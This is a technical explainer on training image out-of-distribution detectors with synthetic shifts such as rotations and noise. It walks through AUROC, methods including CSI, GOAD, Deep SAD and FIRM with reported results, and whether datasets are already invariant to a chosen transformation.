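# Choosing synthetic shifts for out-of-distribution detection: matching the transformation to the data

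## What surrogate outliers are and why detectors are trained with them

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input to a machine-learning system comes from the same source as the system's training data. A detector should accept inputs from that source, which are called in-distribution, and flag all others as out-of-distribution. Without this check, a classifier assigns every input to one of its categories. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie and labels it as a dish.

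Suppose an engineer trains a detector only on photographs of aeroplanes, and a user then gives it a photograph of a bird, which also has wings and perhaps the same blue sky behind it. The training set doesn't show what separates aeroplanes from other things. An ordinary classifier doesn't help, because with a single label it can reach a perfect training score by answering "aeroplane" every time. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei et al., 2021) describes this trivial solution. It adds that Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal data close to one central point, ends up mapping every input there if training runs too long.

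A surrogate outlier is an artificial example that stands in for the real outliers missing from the training data. For example, an engineer might turn aeroplane photographs upside down, or add noise to them, and train the network to tell the altered pictures from the originals. The network can then no longer do well in training by giving every picture the same answer. Whether this training also helps it detect birds as outliers depends as much on the alteration as on the photographs.

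### Scores, thresholds and AUROC

Most detectors compute a score s(x) that should be high when the input x is in-distribution. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every input that scores below it. Some papers, such as *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023), reverse the score so that a high value means abnormal.

Suppose four aeroplanes score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and four outliers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. A threshold of 0.45 accepts all the aeroplanes but also accepts the outlier at 0.7. Raising the threshold to 0.75 rejects every outlier but also rejects half of the aeroplanes. No threshold classifies all eight correctly, and which error matters more depends on the application.

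Researchers therefore usually report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which needs no threshold. The curve plots the share of in-distribution inputs that the detector accepts against the share of outliers that it wrongly accepts, as the threshold moves from high to low. The area equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random outlier, so one can calculate it by counting pairs, of which there are 4 × 4 = 16 here. The aeroplanes at 0.9 and 0.8 each outscore all four outliers, which gives 8 pairs. Those at 0.6 and 0.5 each outscore every outlier except the one at 0.7, which gives 6 more. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%.

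A detector that scores at random gets an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%. An AUROC far below 50% means that the outliers systematically score higher than the in-distribution data. *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) lists an AUROC of 8.3% for two models that estimate the probability of an image directly, with everyday photographs as the in-distribution data and pictures of house numbers as the outliers. Results like this are one reason researchers looked for other scores.

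### What counts as an outlier

The aeroplane detector belongs to the one-class setting, where the training data come from a single class and every other class counts as an outlier. A benchmark with ten classes yields ten such tasks, one for each class, and researchers normally report the mean result. In the unlabelled multi-class setting, the training set mixes several classes without labels, and the outliers come from other datasets. In the labelled multi-class setting, the labels are available too, so the probability that a classifier assigns to its most likely class can serve as a simple score. The system usually also has to classify the inputs it accepts. Tack and colleagues tested their method, CSI, in all three settings, but they compared different shifts on photographs only in the one-class setting.

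Outliers can also be grouped by how they differ from the training data. A semantic shift is a change in what the image shows, such as a class that was absent from training. A covariate shift is a change only in how the image looks. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it as a change in the distribution of inputs while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two shifts as separate axes, with an unknown bicycle as an example of semantic shift and familiar objects at night as an example of covariate shift.

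Whether a detector should flag a familiar object that looks different, such as an aeroplane at dusk, depends on its purpose. A factory detector should flag a scratched panel even though it is still a panel. In a detector of new classes, the same behaviour is a false alarm, and apparently a common one. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found that methods intended for semantic shift rely mostly on covariate shift, and so tend to reject familiar objects that look different. Benchmarks can hide this problem. Tack and colleagues noticed that two standard sets of outlier images carried artefacts from faulty resizing. When they repaired one of them, a set of scenes called LSUN, the AUROC of an earlier rotation-based detector fell from 89.2% to 77.7%.

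The distinction matters especially for synthetic shifts, because a rotated or noisy aeroplane is still an aeroplane. The detector is trained on changes in appearance, even though it often has to detect changes in content.

Five datasets recur in this work. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 very small photographs (50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing) in ten classes, including aeroplanes, birds and trucks. CIFAR-100 is the same size, and one-class studies group its hundred classes into 20 superclasses. ImageNet-30 has 39,000 training and 3,000 test photographs in 30 classes. The Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) contains pictures of surface patterns, which Tack and colleagues treat as having no right way up. MVTec AD, which Yang and colleagues consider the most popular academic benchmark for anomaly detection, is an industrial inspection dataset for finding defects in manufactured goods.

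### Uniform negatives and where they fail

The idea of making up the missing class is older than deep learning, and Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, worked out why it is sound. Draw artificial points from some known distribution, the reference distribution, and mix them with the real data so that a fraction s of the mixture is real. Let h(x) be the density of the real data at x relative to the reference, so that h(x) = 3 means that the data are three times as dense there. The probability that a point found at x is real is then

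s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s),

and this exceeds one half exactly when h(x) > (1 − s)/s. So the best possible classifier of real against artificial points puts its boundary where the density of the data crosses a fixed level. With equal numbers of real and artificial points the level is 1. With one artificial point for every nine real ones it falls to 1/9, and the accepted region grows. As the level approaches zero, the region approaches the support of the data, meaning the set of places where data occur at all. Outlier detection has turned into ordinary classification, with an ordinary error rate by which to compare methods.

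The result holds for any suitable reference distribution, but the choice determines h and therefore what counts as an anomaly. One seemingly neutral choice is a uniform distribution over a box around the data, which *Learning Minimum Volume Sets with Support Vector Machines* (Davenport, Baraniuk and Scott, 2006) describes as a noninformative prior on anomalies. It does well in few dimensions. On the paper's five benchmark datasets, which had 2 to 20 dimensions, training against artificial points consistently beat a one-class support vector machine, a standard method that fits its boundary to the real data alone.

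Scattering artificial outliers uniformly around the data fails for images, which have thousands of dimensions, one for each colour value of each pixel. Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, illustrate the problem with two boxes. The data fill a box with edges of length 1, and the artificial outliers are scattered over a box with edges of length 1.1. In ten dimensions, the larger box has 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the volume of the smaller, so more than a third of the artificial points fall inside the smaller box. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 dimensions. The same 10% margin then gives a volume ratio of about 10¹²⁷, so no feasible sample would put even one point inside the data's box.

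The number of artificial outliers needed becomes a serious problem long before that. Tax and Duin used artificial outliers to tune a one-class classifier on handwritten digits. They compressed the images from 1,024 dimensions to about 30 and generated the outliers in a sphere, which fits the data more tightly than a box. They still needed 100,000 outliers for a reasonably confident estimate, compared with 400 real training images of the digit.

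Outliers far from the data are poor training material. A uniformly random image looks like television static, and a network can tell it from an aeroplane because static has no smooth areas, without learning anything about wings. In *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) argue more generally that distant outliers are trivial to classify and may even pull the boundary away from the data. They also compared eleven kinds of artificial outlier on 16 tabular datasets, testing the resulting classifiers on both genuine and artificial outliers. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. Training on outliers drawn uniformly from a box gave a median of 0.21, compared with 0.49 for outliers drawn from a bell curve fitted to the normal data and 0.42 for real rows with scaled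 Gaussian noise added. Scores for the uniform outliers also fell the most as the number of attributes grew.

But closeness alone was not enough. Another method, which adds a little uniform noise to real rows, gave a median of 0, and Steinbuss and Böhm suspect that its outliers may be too close to the real data to be useful. These results are for tabular data, so the exact figures apply only loosely to images, but every image transformation can also produce outliers that are too far from the real data or too close to it.

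### Transforming real examples

One method from Davenport and colleagues keeps negatives near the data by drawing them from small spheres around the real points. For images, transforming the real examples is an easier way to achieve something similar. A rotated photograph of an aeroplane still has the edges, colours and lighting of a photograph, so a network can't distinguish it from the originals by checking for static. The network has to learn how aeroplanes normally sit in the frame.

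Training against rotated copies makes a detector less general, because it relies on real outliers differing from the data in the features that reveal orientation. Yoo and colleagues describe replacing uniform negatives with transformed ones as a move to non-uniform priors, each with its own bias, and they demonstrate this bias with aeroplanes. When they added rotated aeroplanes to a detector's training, it improved on average and caught birds, frogs and deer more reliably, but it became worse at catching cars and trucks than the same kind of detector trained without surrogate outliers. On textures, training with rotated images can make detection worse, because a rotated texture is as normal as the original.

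One can also train a detector against real photographs from elsewhere instead of artificial examples, a practice known as outlier exposure. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) reports that deep image detectors do not seem to need massive numbers of negatives when the outliers are natural images. But the choice of outside collection also introduces bias. Yoo and colleagues point out that published studies have used different collections for different test sets, which makes it hard to judge how the method would perform against unanticipated outliers.

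### Contrastive learning and the two roles of a transformation

Tack and colleagues build their detector on contrastive learning, a way of training a network on images without labels. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation. They start from SimCLR, in which each training step takes a batch of images and makes two randomly altered copies of every image by cropping, mirroring and changing the colours. Training pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes them away from those of the copies of all other images in the batch. A batch of 512 images gives 1,024 copies, each with one positive partner and 1,022 negatives.

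To do well at this, the network must keep what the two copies share, such as the shape of the aeroplane, and discard what the alterations changed, such as the tint or exact framing. A new image is probably an outlier if its representation is far from those of all the training images. The choice of alterations therefore determines which differences the representation preserves.

A positive transformation produces an image that training treats as equivalent to the original. For example, training gives a picture of an aeroplane and a crop of it similar representations. A shifting transformation, or shift, produces an image that training treats as a different picture. If the shift is a rotation, training pushes the representation of the rotated aeroplane away from that of the upright one. Some methods also train the network to recognise which shift produced an image.

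The same operation can serve as either a positive transformation or a shift. Earlier experiments with SimCLR found that rotation sometimes made representations worse as a positive transformation, and standard practice was to leave it out. Tack and colleagues used it as a shift instead, which improved outlier detection on photographs and barely changed ordinary classification. A simple classifier on top of the CIFAR-10 representation reached 90.19% accuracy with rotation as a shift and 90.48% without it.

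## How a transformed image is used in training and scoring

The simplest way to train with a shift such as rotation is to turn each photograph by a known angle and train an ordinary classifier to predict that angle. This needs no contrastive learning, and nobody has to annotate the images because the angle serves as the label.

### Predicting the transformation

In *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, Golan and El-Yaniv (2018) built a detector by training a network to predict which of 72 transformations had produced each picture. The transformations were every combination of two mirror states (flipped or not), nine translations (shifted by a quarter of the image in either direction or not at all along each axis) and four rotations. They applied all 72 to every training image.

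To score a new image, the detector applies the same 72 transformations to it and runs the network on every result. The simple version of the score is the average probability that the network assigns to the correct answer:

score(x) = (1/k) · Σⱼ p(j | Tⱼ(x)),

where Tⱼ is the j-th transformation and k is their number. An aeroplane should score high, because the network has learned where the wings, nose and sky appear in each version. A bird offers different cues, so the network should make more mistakes on it. The full version of the score looks at all 72 probabilities and compares them with the pattern typical of training images under the same transformation. It models each pattern with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. A confusion that is common among the training images then counts for little against a new one.

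On one-class CIFAR-10, the full version reached a mean AUROC of 86.0%, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD. To check what such a network learns, Golan and El-Yaniv trained one on handwritten 3s, then adjusted the pixels of a 0 step by step to raise its score. The 0 came to resemble a 3, so the network had learned about the shape of a 3 as well as its orientation.

The method assumes that the network can learn the labels. Golan and El-Yaniv tested this with only two transformations, leaving a digit alone or mirroring it. With 8s as the normal data and 3s as the outliers, the AUROC was 64.6%. A mirrored 8 is still an 8, so the network can do no better than give each answer a probability of about one half, and every 8 gets roughly the same middling score. A 3's score depends on what the network happens to output for a digit it has never seen. When 3s were the normal data and 8s the outliers, the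 AUROC was 95.7%, because a mirrored 3 is plainly different from a 3. When 8s were again the normal data and 3s the outliers, but a translation by seven pixels replaced the mirroring, the AUROC was 91.9%.

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) splits the prediction into three, with separate network outputs for rotation, vertical translation and horizontal translation. The score adds up the probabilities of the correct answers over all 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. This reached 90.1% on one-class CIFAR-10, compared with 83.3% for predicting rotation alone. On ImageNet-30, rotation alone gave 65.3% and adding translation gave 77.9%. Adding self-attention, which relates distant parts of the image, and a prediction of whether the image had been resized raised this to 85.7%. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that predicting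 rotation forces a network to model shape. Stripes may be enough to identify a zebra, but they don't show whether it is upside down.

The same paper combined transformation prediction with outlier exposure. The network also trained on transformed versions of outside photographs, for which the target output was an equal probability for every answer. The CIFAR-10 result rose from 90.1% to 95.6%.

When class labels are available, a network can learn to predict rotation as well as class. With all ten CIFAR-10 classes as the in-distribution data, Hendrycks and colleagues added rotation prediction and raised the mean AUROC over eight sets of outliers from 91.4% to 96.2%. The largest gain, from 87.9% to 97.4%, was on textures. A likely reason is that a texture has no right way up, so the network can't predict its rotation well, and the poor predictions mark it as an outlier.

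Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, pointed out a weakness in all these scores. A classifier has to divide a total probability of one among the transformations it knows. For a transformed outlier none of the answers is right, because the image belongs to none of the groups in the training data, and yet the classifier may favour the nominally correct answer by accident. Their method, GOAD, measures distances instead. The network f maps each transformed image to a point, and each transformation m has a centre cₘ, the average of its training points. Training moves each point towards its own centre until the nearest wrong centre is farther away by a set margin. The probability that transformation m produced the image x′ is then

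P(m | x′) = (exp(−‖f(x′) − cₘ‖²) + ε) / (Σⱼ exp(−‖f(x′) − cⱼ‖²) + Mε),

where M is the number of transformations and ε is a small constant. The anomaly score applies every transformation to the input and adds up the negative logarithms of the probabilities of the correct answers.

The constant ε matters for inputs that are far from every centre. For example, if an input's squared distances from two centres are 100 and 103, the nearer centre gets a probability of 95% without ε, although the input resembles neither group. With an ε of one millionth, the exponentials are negligible by comparison and both probabilities are almost exactly one half.

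GOAD reached 88.2% on one-class CIFAR-10. Bergman and Hoshen also reran the 72-way classifier without its Dirichlet step and got 81.6%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale clothing images, leaving out that step lowered the result far more, from 93.5% to 79.8%. This drop is hard to reconcile with Golan and El-Yaniv's description of their simple score as only slightly worse.

Later evidence for the distance-based form is weak. When Tack and colleagues retrained the older methods on one common network, GOAD got 85.1% on CIFAR-10, below the 88.4% of plain rotation prediction and the 89.8% of rotation with translation. On tabular data, *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) replaced GOAD's distances with an ordinary classifier, which did better in two of four comparisons and worse in the other two. GOAD's more lasting contribution is to data other than images, such as tables of network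 traffic. It replaces rotations with random affine maps, which multiply the input by a random matrix and add a random vector, and so can be applied to such data. On images, these maps performed worse than rotations because they scramble the local arrangement of pixels that image networks rely on.

### Contrasting an image with its shifted copies

CSI, the method of Tack and colleagues, keeps the prediction task but adds it to a contrastive one. For a single copy x with its positive partner x⁺, the contrastive loss is

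L(x) = −log [ exp(sim(x, x⁺)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(x, x′)/τ) ],

where the sum runs over the partner and all the negatives. Here sim is the cosine similarity of two representations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature τ, which Tack and colleagues set to 0.5, controls how much the most similar negatives dominate the sum.

The con-SI loss ("contrasting shifted instances") is the average of this quantity over an enlarged batch. The batch contains 128 photographs, each in four orientations (0°, 90°, 180° and 270°), instead of 512 different photographs. As in SimCLR, each of the 512 resulting images becomes two randomly altered copies. A photograph of an aeroplane, for example, therefore accounts for eight of the 1,024 images in the batch.

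Each of the two upright copies has the other as its positive partner. Its 1,022 negatives are the six copies of the same aeroplane in other orientations and the 1,016 copies of the other 127 photographs. The six are the hardest to separate from it because they show the same wings, runway and light. If these six were the only negatives, and the network ignored orientation and gave the partner and all six a similarity of 0.9, the loss would be log 7, or about 1.95. If it kept the partner's similarity at 0.9 and reduced the others to 0, the loss would fall to about 0.69. To do this, the network has to represent which way up the aeroplane is.

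The cls-SI loss ("classifying shifted instances") is transformation prediction. An extra layer on top of the network outputs a probability for each shift, and the loss is the average of −log p(S | x_S) over all copies, where S is the shift that produced the copy x_S. The eight copies of the aeroplane carry four labels, two copies to each. Pure guessing gives a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. The full loss is

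L_CSI = L_con-SI + λ · L_cls-SI,

and Tack and colleagues set λ to 1 in all their experiments.

### The CSI score

After training, CSI scores a new image x against the training images x₁, x₂ and so on:

s_con(x) = maxₘ sim(z(xₘ), z(x)) · ‖z(x)‖.

Here z(x) is the representation of x. The first factor is the similarity to the nearest training image, and the second is the norm, or length, of the representation. Tack and colleagues found that training makes the representations of in-distribution images longer than those of outliers, which is surprising because the loss uses only directions. They suspect that lengthening two representations is an easy way to align their directions, since the same distance between them then makes a smaller angle. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, similarity alone gave 90.1%, the norm alone 92.7%, and the product 93.3%.

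The detector then repeats the comparison in each orientation. It rotates the new image by 90°, compares it with the training images at 90°, and does the same for the other angles:

s_con-SI(x) = Σ_S λ_S · s_con(S(x); {S(xₘ)}).

The weight λ_S is one divided by the average norm of the training images under shift S, which stops any orientation from dominating the sum. If the average norm at 90° is 25, an aeroplane with a similarity of 0.95 and a norm of 26 contributes 0.99 at that angle, and a bird with a similarity of 0.8 and a norm of 20 contributes 0.64. A similar sum, s_cls-SI, adds the extra layer's raw output for the correct shift in each orientation. The final score is s_con-SI + s_cls-SI, averaged over random crops and colour changes of the input.

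These steps make scoring slow. The CIFAR-10 result was 92.2% with four random copies of each test image and 94.1% with 40, or 94.3% when Tack and colleagues left out the most extreme crops. The search for the nearest training image is easier to shorten, since replacing the training set with cluster centres numbering 1% of its size lowered the result by only 0.1 points.

Tack and colleagues measured what each part of the loss contributes on one-class CIFAR-10, using the matching score for each version. Plain SimCLR, which uses no shift, reached 87.9%. Classifying the rotations without contrasting them gave 88.6%, about the same as the 88.4% from their rerun of an earlier rotation-prediction method. Contrasting without classifying gave 91.6%, and the full loss gave 94.3%. Using both parts added 6.4 points to plain SimCLR, more than the separate gains of 0.7 and 3.7 combined, so the network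 seems to learn different things from the two tasks.

When Tack and colleagues scored a single copy of each image with the fully trained network, using only s_con, they got 91.3%. Training with rotations therefore accounts for a little over half of the improvement over plain SimCLR, and using the rotations again at test time accounts for the rest.

Con-SI assumes that a shifted image looks different from the unshifted data. For rotated textures this is false, but training still pushes the original and the rotated copy apart. The network can separate them, as it can any two different pictures, but it has to use details unrelated to what makes an image an outlier. Cls-SI also gives the network labels it can't learn, as with the mirrored 8s, so an unsuitable shift harms CSI in two ways. In the texture test by Tack and colleagues, rotation made CSI worse than plain SimCLR, but the test does not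 show which of the two losses was responsible.

### Pushing outliers away from a compact group

Con-SI also pushes upright aeroplanes away from each other. The 1,022 negatives of an upright copy include 254 upright copies of other aeroplanes, which a detector should treat as the same kind. Another family of objectives gathers the normal data into one compact group and pushes only the outliers away.

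Deep SAD, from Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, does this with a single centre c. Like Deep SVDD, it maps each image x to a point φ(x) and scores it by its distance from the centre. Apart from a standard penalty on large network weights, the loss is

- ‖φ(x) − c‖² for a normal image,
- 1 / ‖φ(x) − c‖² for a known anomaly.

The loss for an anomaly is the inverse of its squared distance, so an anomaly at a squared distance of 0.1 adds 10 to the loss, and one at a squared distance of 10 adds only 0.1. Ruff and colleagues first tried subtracting the squared distance for anomalies. That loss has no lower limit, because a point can always move farther out, and training diverged. The inverse cannot fall below zero. It also lets anomalies lie in any direction, which is useful because anomalies such as scratches and dents need not resemble each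 other. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) keeps the distance score for both Deep SVDD and Deep SAD and analyses detectors after training, without changing the objective.

Ruff and colleagues designed the second term for a small number of real, labelled anomalies. If an engineer puts rotated images there instead, the loss treats every rotated image as abnormal. For textures, this can give contradictory labels to images that look the same. Suppose the training set has equal numbers of originals and rotated copies, weighted equally, and the two are indistinguishable. An image at squared distance d then contributes d to the loss when it appears as an original and 1/d when it appears as a rotated copy. The sum d + 1/d is smallest at d = 1 for every image, so the network minimises the loss by placing all images at the same distance from the centre, which makes the score uninformative.

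FIRM, from Lunardi, Banabila and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Representation Modeling for Anomaly Detection*, brings the compact group into contrastive learning. Its loss has the same form as the contrastive loss above, averaged over several positives where an image has more than one. A normal image has as positives its own partner and every other normal image in the batch. A surrogate outlier has only its own partner, so training separates it from the normal images and from all other surrogate outliers. In a batch like CSI's, an upright aeroplane copy would have 255 positives and 768 negatives, and a rotated copy would still have one positive and 1,022 negatives. (The batches that Lunardi and colleagues used for these photographs were much smaller, at 32 images.)

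The table compares FIRM with three alternatives. NT-Xent, the loss used in SimCLR and con-SI, has one positive for every image. SupCon (supervised contrastive learning) puts all normal images in one group and all surrogate outliers in another. Rot-SupCon gives each rotation angle its own group. The results are mean AUROC in per cent, with similarity to the nearest training image as the score. The surrogate outliers were rotated images, except on MVTec AD, where the NSA method made artificial defects by blending patches of an image into other places.

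| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats vs. dogs | MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NT-Xent | 92.2 | 86.3 | 95.7 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| SupCon | 86.5 | 80.7 | 96.4 | 58.2 | 84.3 |
| Rot-SupCon | 92.5 | 85.9 | 96.6 | 89.2 | – |
| FIRM | 93.4 | 87.8 | 96.8 | 90.4 | 95.0 |

SupCon's poor results show that the surrogate outliers need some structure too. Its AUROC was 65.6% on birds and 62.0% on cats. Rot-SupCon, which gives each rotation angle its own group, raised these to 90.4% and 80.3%. Lunardi and colleagues explain that treating dissimilar outliers as interchangeable collapses their representations together and weakens the training signal. The artificial defects on MVTec AD have no natural groups like rotation angles, so Rot-SupCon can't be used there, but FIRM can.

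FIRM's lead over NT-Xent in the table depends partly on how images are scored. When Lunardi and colleagues scored images by the five nearest training images instead of one, NT-Xent rose to 93.0% on CIFAR-10 while FIRM stayed at 93.4%. On CIFAR-100, the gap shrank from 1.5 points to 0.2. But averaging the score over rotations and crops helped FIRM more, raising it to 95.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.2% for NT-Xent. The best version of FIRM reached 95.4%, compared with 94.3% for CSI in 2020 and 86.0% for the original transformation classifier in 2018.

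On MVTec AD, the kind of surrogate outlier mattered at least as much as the loss. Rotation prediction averages only 71.0%, according to figures collected by Lunardi and colleagues. The original NSA detector averages 95.9% and FIRM averages 95.0%, using the same kind of artificial defect but different training objectives. FIRM reached 99.2% after Lunardi and colleagues switched to more realistic defects generated by a diffusion model and trained on small patches instead of whole images. They made both changes together, so it's unclear how much each contributed.

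### Rotated images against outside photographs

Lunardi and colleagues also replaced the rotated images with outside photographs from a collection of 300,000 small pictures that excludes the CIFAR classes. The next table gives the AUROC in per cent for each CIFAR-10 class, again using only the nearest training image.

| Normal class | NT-Xent, rotations | FIRM, rotations | NT-Xent, outside photographs | FIRM, outside photographs |
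|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 90.8 | 89.7 | 91.6 | 97.6 |
| Car | 98.7 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 99.2 |
| Bird | 89.0 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 95.8 |
| Cat | 81.7 | 83.9 | 78.9 | 92.1 |
| Deer | 91.0 | 93.6 | 90.3 | 98.1 |
| Dog | 89.4 | 92.7 | 88.3 | 96.2 |
| Frog | 93.4 | 94.5 | 95.8 | 98.8 |
| Horse | 97.8 | 98.1 | 95.0 | 98.6 |
| Ship | 95.4 | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.8 |
| Truck | 95.0 | 95.4 | 95.0 | 98.8 |
| Mean | 92.2 | 93.4 | 91.7 | 97.4 |

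Outside photographs helped FIRM in every class but made no difference to NT-Xent on average. Similarly, Tack and colleagues found that adding outside images to CSI made detection worse. They blamed the contrastive loss for separating the outside images from one another, which they considered an unnecessary burden. The FIRM results suggest a different cause, because FIRM also separates these images and still gains 4 points. Unlike FIRM, NT-Xent doesn't pull normal images together. SupCon does, though it also groups all the outliers together, and it reached 95.5% with outside photographs.

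The outside images still have to suit the data. On Fashion-MNIST they lowered FIRM's best result from 96.8% to 96.2%, perhaps because colour photographs are too easy to tell from greyscale clothing. The scoring method also has to match how the network was trained. Averaging the score over rotated versions of the test image helps a network trained with rotations. It lowered the CIFAR-10 mean from 97.6% to 96.2% for the network trained with outside photographs.

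With rotations, FIRM beat NT-Xent in every class except aeroplanes and cars. Lunardi and colleagues attribute this to surrogate outliers that aren't really outliers. Turning a photograph of an aeroplane by 90° or 180° often gives another plausible photograph, so a loss that gathers upright aeroplanes together and pushes the turned ones away can separate images that are all normal. This explanation fits aeroplanes better than cars, which have an obvious right way up and on which FIRM trailed by only 0.3 points. The large gain from outside photographs doesn't prove that rotation was the wrong choice for aeroplanes, since cats gained slightly more (8.2 points against 7.9). The ranking of the losses on aeroplanes is better evidence. With rotations, NT-Xent scored 90.8% and FIRM 89.7%, while Rot-SupCon and SupCon, which also gather the rotated copies into groups, scored 87.0% and 85.0%.

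## Checking whether the data already contain the transformation

In *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues name two assumptions behind training with transformed images as surrogate outliers. (Their method trains without shifts and is unrelated to the NSA method for artificial defects.) The first assumption is that the data are not fully or partly invariant to the transformation, which is doubtful for aeroplanes under rotation. The second is that transformed images are a good proxy for real outliers. Whether the second holds depends on the images the detector receives in use, but an engineer can check the first with the training images alone.

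### Why a shift fails on invariant data

A dataset is invariant to a transformation if applying it leaves the distribution of images unchanged. Chiu and Bloem-Reddy (2023), in *Non-parametric Hypothesis Tests for Distributional Group Symmetry*, define this for a group of transformations, meaning a set in which any two members combine into another member and each member has an inverse. The four quarter turns are an example. A distribution P is invariant if

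P(g⁻¹A) = P(A)

for every transformation g in the group and every set of images A. Here g⁻¹A contains the images that g turns into members of A, so a random image must be as likely to belong to A after the transformation as before it.

The condition applies to the distribution as a whole, so single images may still change a great deal. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, contrast baseballs, which appear in photographs at any angle, with coffee mugs, which don't. Rotating a photograph of a baseball changes most of its pixels, but someone could just as easily have taken the rotated photograph.

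If the data are invariant to a shift T, then for any detector that gives each image x a score s(x), the scores s(x) and s(T(x)) have the same distribution. When an original and a shifted image are drawn independently, each is equally likely to score higher, so the AUROC is 50% (counting ties as half). A larger network can memorise which training images were shifted, but it can't do better than 50% on new images.

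The same reasoning limits a network that predicts which of K equally frequent transformations produced an image. By Bayes' rule, the probability that transformation j produced the image x′ is

p(j | x′) = pⱼ(x′) / Σᵢ pᵢ(x′),

where pⱼ is the density of images after transformation j. If the data are invariant to all K transformations, these densities are equal and every probability is 1/K. The best possible loss is then −log(1/K) = log K, the same as for pure guessing, and the best accuracy is 1/K. For other data, the best loss is log K minus the mutual information between image and label, which measures how much the image reveals about the transformation.

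### Partly invariant data

Most collections of photographs are partly invariant to rotation. In *Rotation Has Two Sides*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) call an image rotation-agnostic if it has no definite upright orientation. They labelled the CIFAR-10 training images by hand and found that 9.1% were rotation-agnostic on average, as were 15.3% of the aeroplanes. Many of the rotation-agnostic aeroplanes and birds are seen from below against the sky.

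Suppose a fraction r of the images look equally normal at all four rotations and a classifier recognises the orientation of all the others perfectly. It is right about a quarter of the time on the first group, so its best accuracy is

(1 − r) + r/4 = 1 − 0.75r.

With r = 9.1% this gives 93.2%, and with r = 15.3% it gives 88.5%. If these images look normal at only two of the four rotations, as vertical stripes do upright and upside down, the classifier can narrow the answer to two angles, and the best accuracy is 1 − 0.5r.

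The formula can also convert a measured accuracy into an upper limit on the share of images that are equally normal at all four angles. For a rotation classifier with 80% accuracy on new images, that limit is about 27%, since 0.20/0.75 ≈ 0.27. The true share is probably lower, because real classifiers also make mistakes on images with an obvious right way up.

AUROC is much less sensitive to such images. An ideal detector confuses an original with a rotated copy only if both are rotation-agnostic, which happens with probability r², and it still ranks half of those pairs correctly. The best possible AUROC is therefore 1 − r²/2, or 98.8% for the aeroplanes. AUROC between originals and rotated copies can thus be nearly perfect even when a sizeable minority of images remain normal after rotation.

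### Why noise is different

Independent Gaussian noise never leaves ordinary image data unchanged. If a pixel has variance Var(x) across the dataset and the noise has variance σ², then

Var(x + noise) = Var(x) + σ².

No dataset with finite variance is invariant to added independent noise, because the noise raises the variance and so changes the distribution. For example, if a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of 0.25, its variance is 0.0625, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises that to 0.0725. Adding more noise raises the variance again, whereas four quarter turns restore the original image.

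Clipping pixel values to the allowed range creates an exception, because repeatedly adding noise and clipping eventually produces a distribution of images that another round doesn't change. These images are pure static, so the exception doesn't matter for photographs.

Noise therefore always passes the invariance check, on textures as well as on aeroplanes, but that doesn't make it a good surrogate outlier. In a patch of clear sky, neighbouring pixels have nearly equal values. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 makes them differ by typically about 0.14. A network can detect this with a single filter that subtracts each pixel from its neighbour, so noisy photographs can be as poor training material as pure static.

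Networks do take shortcuts of this sort. In *Visual Chirality*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell photographs from their mirror images, using 700,000 Instagram pictures of people. It reached 92% accuracy on new pictures, though people often find the task hard. Heat maps of the regions that influenced its answers often highlighted the corners, where JPEG compression leaves asymmetric traces. When Lin and colleagues fed the network random crops instead of resized pictures, accuracy fell to 80%, and in one example the heat map moved to a shirt collar, whose buttons do reveal mirroring.

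On photographs from another collection, the network trained on resized pictures reached only 57%, and the one trained on crops reached 59%. The change of subject matter may explain part of this drop, but one would expect such a drop if the networks had also learned traces of how the Instagram pictures were processed. In a separate experiment, Lin and colleagues found that networks could distinguish random static, which has no content, from its mirror image after JPEG compression.

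### Predicting transformations that the data already contain

Pal, Nallamothu and Savvides (2019), in *Towards a Hypothesis on Visual Transformation based Self-Supervision*, generalized the concern about invariance. They hypothesized that a network trained to predict transformations learns a less useful representation when the data already contain those transformations. Each angle counts separately, so photographs tilted by a few degrees don't rule out a task based on quarter turns.

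They attribute this to conflicting labels, as with the mirrored 8s. If rotating one training image by 90° makes it almost identical to another, the network can fit both labels only by amplifying tiny differences between the two images, so it learns noise.

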